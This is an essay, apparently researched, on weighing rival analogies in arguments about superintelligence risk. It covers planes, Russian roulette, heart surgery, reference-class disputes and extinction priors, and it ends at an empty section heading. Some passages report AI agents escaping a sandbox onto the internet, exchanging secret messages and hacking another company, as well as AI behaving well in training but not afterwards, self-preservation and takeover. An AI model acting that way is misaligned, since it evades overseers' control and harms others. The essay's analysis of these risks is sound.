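# Judging rival everyday analogies in arguments about AI risk

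## Everyday comparisons in the argument over AI risk

Comparisons with everyday choices play a large part in the public argument about the dangers of AI. People who want to slow AI development compare it to boarding a plane that its own engineers distrust, or to Russian roulette, while people who want it to go ahead compare it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without one. The familiar situation in each analogy, such as the plane or the operation, is its source case, and the situation it is meant to help people think about is its target case. All the comparisons below have the same target case, the decision to build or delay superintelligence.

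Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it, but the leading AI companies are working toward it, and some of the people who know the technology best think it could kill everyone.

### The danger and how people measure it

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) breaks the case for that fear into three claims. The first is that people could build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The second is that this could happen fairly soon. The third is that unless the builders give the machine goals that fit human welfare (the problem of alignment), it may end up with other goals and put them first.

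Häggström supports the first claim by pointing out that evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence, and that thinking is a kind of information processing, which doesn't need a biological brain. He regards the second claim as much more open to dispute. The third rests partly on the theory that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any ultimate goal, and that almost any ultimate goal gives it reason to preserve itself and gather resources. It also rests partly on experience, since developers keep finding misbehavior that they had tried to train out of their systems. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI set AI agents a series of very hard tasks and meant to keep them off the internet. More than a thousand of the agents found a way onto it, exchanged secret messages and broke into another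 company's computers. A common reply is that a program without a body can only produce text. Häggström answers that AI agents already have internet access, and that an AI without robots could get people to do things for it.

The catastrophe probability, often called P(doom), is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone or permanently ends human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several public estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has said as much as 20 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25 percent for things going "really, really badly," a broader outcome than extinction. None of these figures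 is based on a record of past cases. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess."

People usually turn a probability into a decision by calculating an expected value: they multiply how good or bad each possible outcome is by its probability, then add the results. Häggström does this for a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and finds that releasing it would kill 8,000 people on average. Häggström doesn't treat that result as conclusive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, in which a slim chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else, and decision theorists still disagree about whether to trust such calculations. This worry mostly goes away at 10 or 20 percent, because the probability is no longer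 tiny.

The answer also depends on whose lives go into the sum. The person-affecting view is that one should judge a choice by its effects on people who exist anyway, and leave out those it might bring into existence. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, draws this distinction and notes that 170,000 people die every day. That makes about 620 million in ten years. Suppose superintelligence would have saved them all, and suppose a ten-year delay would make it safer. On the person-affecting view, with eight billion lives at stake, the delay pays only if it lowers the catastrophe probability by about eight percentage points. Now let future people in. An older estimate of Bostrom's, which Häggström cites, is that 10<sup>16</sup> humans could yet live on Earth. With that many lives at stake, a reduction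 of one in sixteen million is enough. (The sum counts lives and ignores how long each one lasts.)

People who fear AI don't all hold the impersonal view, and those who welcome it don't all hold the other. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future generations but has come to think it an impractical detour, since there is little reason to argue about people a million years away if AI threatens to kill everyone now alive by 2030.

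### Comparisons that favor caution

House insurance and seat belts are the mildest of the cautious comparisons, and they come from everyday conversation more than from any particular author. Most houses never burn down and most car journeys end safely, but people still buy insurance and wear seat belts because the possible loss is so much greater than the premium or the effort of fastening a belt. People who use these comparisons argue that society should likewise spend money on AI safety even if catastrophe is unlikely. But a driver who wears a seat belt is still driving, so the comparisons give no reason against building superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by AI experts and public figures, has the same limit. It places extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk that the world should make a priority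 of reducing, but it doesn't address whether anyone should stop building superintelligence.

The plane comparison goes further, since a passenger can refuse to board. It was popular in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. In another version, the engineers who built the plane express the doubts, and the figure comes from a survey of AI researchers.

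By late November the comparison had reached political newsletters. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) would get off such a plane at once and would also refuse a bottle of water with a 10 percent chance of being poisoned. The newsletter leaves out a detail of the Axios version, in which Boeing has not yet built the dangerous plane. The natural conclusion there is that Boeing shouldn't build it until it knows how. Because the newsletter's plane is already about to leave, the natural conclusion is to get off.

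Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI to aircraft and medicines. In remarks printed in *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, he observed that a manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate before it can sell an aircraft, and that a medicine must go through extensive clinical trials. If AI is like these products, its developers should have to show that it is safe before they sell it.

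Russian roulette is the harshest of the familiar comparisons. A revolver with one round in six chambers kills the player about 17 percent of the time, which is within Hinton's range. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, think this figure is far too low. They argue that even "safer AI" amounts to playing "with a live round in almost every chamber," a risk of roughly 83 percent if five of six chambers are loaded. To control a superintelligence, they argue, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both, and nobody will be able to do this for a mind so far above their own. They recommend a pause and add that there is no hurry.

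Russell uses the same image to argue for government intervention, where Hunt and Yampolskiy use it to argue for a pause. In April 2024, the ITU reported, Russell called it unacceptable that private companies play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain." Someone who plays roulette alone risks only their own life, but in Russell's version the player keeps the winnings and puts everyone else at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said governments that allow this are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty."

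Häggström's comparison is less famous but more exact. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years left to live would give up an expected five months of life to save those five minutes, so any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this to an AI company's decision to release a more powerful model, and argues that the differences between the two cases make the company's duty of restraint even stronger than the driver's.

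Politicians and company figures also use everyday comparisons. Sanders told reporters in the spring of 2026 that "we're building a runaway train," and in September announced legislation for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said at the Hinton Lectures 2026 that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on an AI takeover. This comparison gives the odds but leaves out what one stands to win by playing and what one stands to lose by declining. Joe Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, found the remark hard to square with Christiano's position, and asked why researchers who believed it wouldn't spend their days ripping the wires out of the walls. That question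 is fair if one can safely decline to flip the coin, but less obviously fair if the alternative is also deadly.

### The heart patient

Bostrom starts from that alternative. He rejects the roulette comparison, naming Hunt, Yampolskiy and Russell among the writers who have used it. He thinks the better comparison is a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack that accumulates over time. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health.

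In this analogy, the disease stands for the ordinary human condition: aging, illness, accidents, and any other dangers facing civilization. The operation is the launch of superintelligence, which might kill everyone but might also cure diseases and reverse aging. Humanity may wait for better safety research, as a patient may wait for a more skillful surgeon, but in both cases people go on dying of the disease in the meantime.

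Bostrom recognizes the danger of uncontrolled AI. Hunt and Yampolskiy list him among the thinkers whose worries about it they share, and Häggström recommends his 2014 book on the subject to newcomers. But Bostrom argues that refusing the risk leaves no one safe. In his simplest calculation, which takes the person-affecting view, launching immediately is better than never launching if the probability of catastrophe is below about 97 percent. His practical advice is more moderate. He would move quickly until the technology is ready and then be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, and he says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. He also leaves the impersonal view for later work, which is a large omission for readers who hold that view.

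### Same odds, opposite answers

Each of these comparisons is persuasive on its own, but together they support conflicting judgments about the same risk. A 10 percent chance of death is outrageous on a plane, and in the taxi even 1 percent was too much. Yet a heart patient with months to live would very likely accept an operation with a 10 percent chance of death if it promised many years of good health. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk "from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor," but for a drug this surely depends on how sick the patient is.

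So a more accurate catastrophe probability would be welcome but wouldn't settle the matter, because two people could agree on 10 percent and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Even people with similar reasons can accept very different levels of risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate an extinction risk of up to 2 percent, because other things threaten humanity anyway and AI might save it from them. Bostrom also argues from the dangers of doing without AI, but in his simplest model the acceptable risk is almost fifty times as high.

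The choice of comparison can influence opinion. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of AI metaphors, describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward law-and-order measures, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Even in the virus group, a majority still favored law and order. Most of the 55 analogies in the review concern what AI is or does, such as a brain, a tool or a weapon, and readers have to work out what follows from them. The plane and operation analogies instead present a choice and imply the answer.

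Whether that answer carries over to superintelligence depends on how well the source case fits. Five questions help to judge the fit: what happens if no one takes the risky action (the baseline), whether anyone could recover from the loss, whether waiting is possible, who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, and whether anyone knows the odds.

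## What an analogy can and cannot show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: the source case resembles the target case in certain known ways and has some further feature, so the target case plausibly has that feature too. In arguments about AI risk, the further feature is usually a verdict. For example, most people judge that boarding the doubtful plane would be reckless because of certain features of the situation. If building superintelligence has those features, then building it is reckless too.

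An argument by analogy doesn't normally make its conclusion certain, and its support can range from very strong to almost none. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. At the weak extreme, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does.

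### Similarities, differences and unknowns

The economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of an analogy into three groups. The positive analogy is what the two cases share, the negative analogy is where they differ, and the neutral analogy is whatever holds in the source case but may or may not hold in the target. The philosopher Mary Hesse later set such comparisons out in two columns. For the plane, a table in Hesse's style might look like this:

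| | Boarding the plane | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Some who know the machine best think it could kill everyone aboard | Some who know the technology best think it could kill everyone |
| Different | Each passenger can refuse to board | No one can opt out alone |
| Different | Earlier planes have a long safety record | No one has built a superintelligence |
| Unknown | A passenger who stays behind is safe | People may or may not be safe without it |
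| Unknown | Engineers can fix the fault if they have time | Researchers may or may not find a fix |

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because some are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. "Has the same color as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for line segments. Swans of one color tend to flock together, but nobody would conclude that line segments of one length come in groups. According to the encyclopedia, no one has formulated an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical inferences from bad ones.

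The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed structure mapping, an influential alternative to counting. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this standard, the comparison between humanity and a heart patient is a very good analogy, because the disease, the operation and the wait for a better surgeon each have a counterpart on the AI side, and these counterparts affect one another in the same way. It doesn't matter that the patient is one person and humanity is eight billion.

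An analogy can match its target closely and still mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Today's cold Mars matches Antarctica better than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so life was more likely on the earlier Mars, even though it is the worse match. Anyone who uses the heart patient analogy therefore needs to know which features of the patient's situation make the operation a good idea, as well as how closely the two situations match.

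Hesse's answer was that the shared features must be causally connected to the conclusion. That seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing of any cause that tied the twelve to the thirteenth. (Franklin could also propose an experiment to find out, which is harder to recommend for superintelligence.)

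The philosopher Paul Bartha requires more than a resemblance between the two cases, but not a causal link. On his account, the person making the argument must state how the features are linked to the conclusion in the source case, then check that nothing known about the target breaks that link. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so someone might guess that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, one writes out the proof for rectangles, notes what it uses, and checks whether any of that is missing in three dimensions. Similarities that the proof doesn't use can be ignored.

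John Norton, another philosopher, goes further and would give up looking for a general scheme. In his view, each analogical inference gets its strength from a local fact (Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that the moon has mountains, because on Earth sunlight reaches mountaintops first. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way in both places.

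Bartha and Norton disagree about theory, but they would give someone facing the plane comparison much the same advice, which is to find out what connects the features to the verdict. When the verdict is about a choice, the connection is a reason rather than a proof or a law of optics. Here, the reason is whatever makes boarding the plane a bad idea.

### The plane comparison written out

Aristotle already saw that such a reason can be made into a premise. His example was a proposed war between Athens and Thebes. The Thebans' war against the Phocians, their neighbors, had been an evil, so an Athenian war against the Thebans, who were neighbors of Athens, would be an evil too. To get from one war to the other, Aristotle noted, the speaker must assume that war against neighbors is an evil. People who compare AI to a plane usually leave their assumption unspoken. With a 10 percent catastrophe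 probability, and taking "catastrophe" to mean that everyone dies, the full argument might run:

1. A passenger should refuse to board a plane that has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard.
2. Building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.
3. (Hidden) No one should do anything that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone it affects.
4. So no one should build superintelligence.

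The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, so the plane analogy serves only to make premise 3 believable. But premise 3 is false as stated, since it would forbid the heart patient's operation.

One way to repair the argument is to say that no one should take such a chance *when they would lose little by refusing*. This explains why no one should board the plane. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose four of them, on average, by boarding, but only a trip by staying behind. The added condition also allows the heart patient to have the operation. But the argument now needs the further premise that we would lose little by not building superintelligence, which the plane analogy doesn't support and Bostrom denies.

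Another repair is to say that no one may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The heart patient has agreed, so this rule also allows the operation. The argument now needs the extra premise that humanity hasn't agreed to superintelligence, which requires different evidence. Two people can both accept the plane comparison while relying on different unstated premises, and they may not notice until someone proposes a case where those premises lead to different conclusions.

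The operation analogy also has a hidden premise, which is roughly that a person may accept a 10 percent chance of death if refusing means dying within months and success means many more years of life. Few would dispute that. But the analogy assumes that people today are in a similar position, which is harder to defend because most of them can expect to live for decades without superintelligence. A defender of the analogy has to argue for a principle that covers slower deaths too.

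Writing the argument out also makes it easier to see which part an objection targets. A critic can reject the verdict about the source case, reject the hidden principle, or deny that the target has the features the principle mentions. *AI is Like…* describes a legal dispute of the last kind. People suing the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics of the analogy replied that the systems store no such copies. If the critics are right, the analogy fails on that point, regardless of the verdict about collages. A failed comparison can still be useful, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that it is an important lesson in itself to learn that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI because the two technologies differ.

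### Explaining, testing consistency and estimating odds

People use analogies for at least three jobs, and much of the confusion about them comes from mixing the jobs up.

Analogies are easiest to use for explaining. Some people find it hard to see how an AI could behave well throughout its training and badly afterwards. Hearing about a chimpanzee that is gentle when young and attacks its keeper as an adult makes the idea clear to them. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands the idea, but it doesn't show whether AI will in fact behave that way.

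An analogy can also test whether someone's judgments are consistent. Suppose a person would refuse to board the plane, accepts that superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and still wants companies to build it. To be consistent, they must change one of these judgments or name a relevant difference between the cases. They may well have a good answer, such as the benefits we would lose by doing without AI, but until they give one, their position looks arbitrary.

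Estimating a probability is much more demanding. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose small team was working on a new school curriculum. The team members estimated that their proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The similar projects formed a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their record to guide a forecast. They were evidence because there were many of them and the colleague knew how they had ended.

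An analogy can also give weaker support that falls short of a probability. Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of domestic animals, and by his own account the comparison made his hypothesis probable only in "some very slight degree." That was enough to make the hypothesis worth testing. An analogy might likewise lead someone to investigate a danger even if it doesn't show how large the danger is.

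The insurance, plane and surgery comparisons test whether people's judgments about risk are consistent. The people who use them take the probability of catastrophe as given and argue about how to act on it. Axios's figure of one in ten for the imaginary Boeing resembles the figures that AI researchers give for AI, and is not based on the safety record of aircraft. If the researchers' figure fell to one in a billion, the imaginary plane would become safer too, and most people would board it. The death rates of real heart surgery are also no guide to how a superintelligence will treat human beings. So these comparisons are not evidence about how AI will behave. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will be harmless can agree with every verdict about planes and operations and still have no reason to change their mind.

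Even the Russian roulette analogy gives no evidence of how dangerous superintelligence is. Hunt and Yampolskiy use the number of loaded chambers to state their estimate of the danger. Any support for that estimate comes from their argument that people can't control a superintelligence, which would be just as strong or weak without the analogy.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

The best-known complaint about AI analogies concerns those that seem to describe how AI will behave. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, lists ten of them, including Stuart Russell's superior alien species and Geoffrey Hinton's nuclear weapons. Barnett argues that they show almost nothing about real AIs but make listeners think they have a model of one.

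On a podcast, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but maul you when it grows up. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, since people raise both and the retriever almost always turns out fine. Barnett has no objection if the comparison is only meant to show that a well-raised AI could conceivably turn on people. But showing that this is likely would require a reason to think that AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog, and that reason, rather than the analogy, would support the conclusion. Barnett makes a similar complaint about comparing AI training with human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who mostly want other things. Barnett asks why AI training isn't compared instead with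 the way a single person learns over a lifetime.

Barnett's post also forecasts that AIs will grow up inside human society, that people will shape and select them to fill largely human roles, and that progress will probably be gradual. Barnett calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One commenter called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps," arguing that the extrapolation had no explicit model behind it either, and that even the word "straightforward" rests on a metaphor about moving in a straight line.

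This is partly right. Extending a trend assumes that the next few years will be similar to the last few. But that assumption is easier to check than the comparison of AI to a golden retriever, because measurements will show if AI progress stops being gradual, while it is hard to say what measurement would show that the comparison no longer holds.

Other readers defended the chimpanzee analogy. Chris Leong thought it useful against people who assume that an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it like a child, because it reminds them that appearances can deceive. He generally advised pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI lies between the two, and he pointed out that the podcast had roughly done this by also discussing AI as a tool, like Google Maps. Barnett answered that the leading optimists don't think of AI that way, so the rival was too weak to be a fair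 test. Another commenter, RobertM, valued analogies because they let two people quickly see where their ideas of AI differ.

Barnett's complaint about selectively chosen analogies is serious when an analogy is used to estimate a probability, but much less so when it is used to test consistency. If Kahneman's colleague had remembered only the teams that finished early, his forecast would have been worthless. Barnett accepts analogies as evidence when someone has searched for all the relevant cases, not just the convenient ones, though people then have to agree on which cases are relevant. A consistency test can rely on a hand-picked case because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Anyone who holds that a 10 percent chance of death is never acceptable has to deal with the heart patient, even though Bostrom picked that example with care. So while the golden retriever is a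 good answer to the chimpanzee, no similar example would be enough to answer the plane analogy. Someone who would accept for humanity a risk they would refuse for themselves still has to explain why, however many planes land safely.

Barnett would mostly replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself.

### Experiments on persuasion

An audience that hears only one comparison is in a worse position than a philosopher looking for counterexamples. Experiments suggest that irrelevant resemblances can sway even experienced judges. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a further study, irrelevant similarities to past events influenced how 42 political science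 students recommended resolving an imaginary international crisis. These groups were small, but the effect on the coaches is striking because their job includes judging players.

Larger and more recent studies have found smaller effects. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, ran four experiments on whether "lessons of the past" change predictions. In two of them, some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles had helped cause the Second World War, while others read that appeasement at Munich had. Everyone then read a news article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory toward Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. The researchers expected gloomier predictions when American policy repeated the mistake the participant had just read about. Results varied, and the effect across all four experiments was only 0.08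 of a standard deviation, though it was 0.24 among people who knew less than average about the current situation. If the same holds for AI, analogies may influence people's views on superintelligence more than their views on familiar subjects, because most people know little about superintelligence.

Analogies can also win approval for a policy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans were told about a president's response to a foreign policy problem. When the president defended the response with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought it the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when the president used no analogy. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice.

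Experiments on AI have mostly tested words and frames. In a US survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng (2025) collected Americans' own metaphors for AI and sorted them into 20 main types. Together with people's impressions of how warm, competent and humanlike AI is, the metaphors accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in trust in AI and 18 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt it. But this is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may choose darker metaphors.

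Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, can draw firmer conclusions about causes because they randomly assigned their 815 participants to different texts. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," and another said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The humanlike wording made little or no difference. A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned openly of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. Those articles compared AI with nuclear weapons but also included much direct argument, so the experiment doesn't show how much the comparison contributed. It also didn't test the plane analogy against the operation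 analogy.

### Experiments on forecasting

Green and Armstrong's study, published in 2007, is the most useful on whether analogies help people predict correctly. They took eight real conflicts, including a hostile telecoms takeover and a water dispute between neighboring countries, and disguised most of them so that experts wouldn't recognize them. The experts had to pick the actual outcome from a list of three to six. Those who used their unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for random guessing.

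Other experts used a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies. Each expert listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted similarities and differences, scored each conflict for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the listed outcomes. The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-scoring analogy as the forecast, regardless of what the expert predicted. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's own prediction contradicted their analogies, the prediction was right 25 percent of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

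Forecasts from experts who thought of only one analogy were 38 percent accurate, compared with 56 percent for experts who thought of two or more. When the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, accuracy reached 60 percent, though that figure comes from just 23 forecasts. The researchers didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and experts who can think of several analogies may be better forecasters anyway, so the procedure may improve accuracy less than these figures suggest.

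Green and Armstrong also describe the risk of officials relying on a single comparison. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after using the port of Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

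A forecaster using structured analogies for superintelligence would have trouble meeting the conditions under which the method worked best. An expert on strikes can recall several and may have lived through one, but no one has lived through the arrival of a superintelligence. People also disagree about whether the closest cases, such as the evolution of humans or the invention of nuclear weapons, are similar enough to count.

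## Arguments over which comparison applies

Writers on AI have argued for more than twenty years about which past cases are valid comparisons. An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, while an inside view is based on the details of the case at hand. In an October 2005 mailing-list thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested judging predictions of supposedly unprecedented events by checking how often earlier predictions of that kind came true. Another objected that if the right class of cases isn't immediately obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'."

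### Reference-class tennis

Such a dispute is usually called reference-class tennis. Each side answers the other's comparison with a new one, and no shared rule decides between them. The phrase goes back at least to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a blog post by taw (2009). The post discussed judging disputed claims by the class they belong to, and taw thought scientific-sounding predictions of doom were almost certainly wrong. Yudkowsky remarked that many disputes "between would-be rationalists end in a game of reference class tennis." He suspected that people believe things partly on intuition and point to cases that look similar when they try to share that intuition.

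Another reader gave the example of a bear. It is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are dangerous. taw answered that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, but that animals "bigger than me" tend to be dangerous. This third class gives the right answer about bears, but taw might not have chosen it without already knowing that bears are dangerous.

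Yudkowsky's remedy was to stop comparing and examine the thing itself to work out what causes what. One reader objected that this is often too hard, since a student in a classroom can't personally check that a gold atom has 79 protons and not 78. taw thought that people are so bad at reasoning from details that they would do better with even a fairly poor reference class.

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, published in early 2010, describes a dispute over what to compare AI with. taw had classed the expected arrival of self-improving AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with great accelerations in growth. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He projected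 from this that the next economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky compared it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, which suggest that anyone who predicts business as usual will look foolish. He complained that people would learn which comparison was right only when it was too late to help them.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for some questions. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar tasks in the past. He compared predicting the next essay to drawing another ball from the same barrel, and he didn't think farming and self-improving AI came from the same barrel. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He also pointed out that "intelligence"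 and "self-improving" are abstractions too, so Yudkowsky should say what they leave out and how well they had worked in earlier forecasts.

Yudkowsky defined "reference-class tennis" more fully in 2012, while answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might be a tool that gives advice, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky gave three signs of reference-class tennis: everyone has a different favorite class, the new thing resembles the past cases less than they resemble each other, and the speaker uses the class to shut down argument, as if to say that it always happens like that.

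One reader objected that refusing every reference class is another way of playing reference class tennis, because it assigns AI to the class of things best understood through their details. The reply was that, by this logic, atheism is a religion and bald is a hair color. That is a fair answer to the logical point, but someone who rejects all reference classes still needs a reason to trust detailed reasoning about a machine that nobody has built. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky's definition applies only to people who are already reasoning badly, so anyone accused of playing tennis can deny it.

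### One event, many classes

Philosophers knew of the underlying difficulty, called the reference class problem, long before people argued about AI risk. The Victorian logician John Venn observed that every event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach explained why this is a problem for probability. The classes have different frequencies, so a single event seems to have many probabilities. Someone estimating how likely a plane is to crash could look at all aircraft, at aircraft of the same model, or at the same airline's flights over the past ten years, and would get a different number each time.

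Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This often works for aircraft, because even one model may make millions of flights. A reader of taw's post suggested combining the rival classes, which would settle the case of the bear, since large meat-eating land mammals are fairly dangerous. But the narrowest class that fits superintelligence has no members yet, and every class with members leaves out something one side considers essential.

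The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem extends beyond people who define probability as a frequency, because probabilities are always relative to some condition. If he is right, there is no single base rate of catastrophe from superintelligence. There may be one rate for new technologies and another for the arrival of more intelligent species, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

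### Putting numbers on the classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI catastrophe and calculated a prior for each. A prior is a starting estimate that one should adjust for other evidence. The table gives the priors for human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | What the number measures | Range | Weighted average |
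|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

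The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Choices within a single class matter almost as much. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species went extinct soon after humans arrived, which suggests a prior of 50 percent. But if the class is great apes, only one of the eight species has caused extinctions, so Freitas-Groff divides the 50 percent by eight and gets about 6 percent. If the class is all 450 primate species, the result is 0.1 percent.

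The class of threatening inventions has a different weakness, which is that the estimated probability of extinction depends mostly on how many inventions someone thinks would have seemed threatening at the time. No invention has ever killed everyone, so the plain frequency is zero. To avoid treating extinction as impossible, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction that gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for *n* inventions and no extinctions. Seven threatening inventions would give about 6 percent, and eighty would give about 0.6 percent.

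Even people who agreed on all the classes and weights could get different answers, depending on how they averaged the results. The ordinary average of the fifty-year results is nearly 4 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is about 0.03 percent. Overall, Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control is higher, at 5 to 60 percent, and Freitas-Groff expects the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control to lie between the two ranges.

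Freitas-Groff considers the tennis objection and finds it "informative but not all that damning," because some classes are more plausible than others, and because the exercise shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. This second advantage is real. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent must be leaning on what humans did to other animals, on some of the worst records for product defects, or on arguments about AI in particular. But the table can't tell them whether they are right to do so. (Whether any estimate of this probability is reliable is a separate question.)

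### "AI is different"

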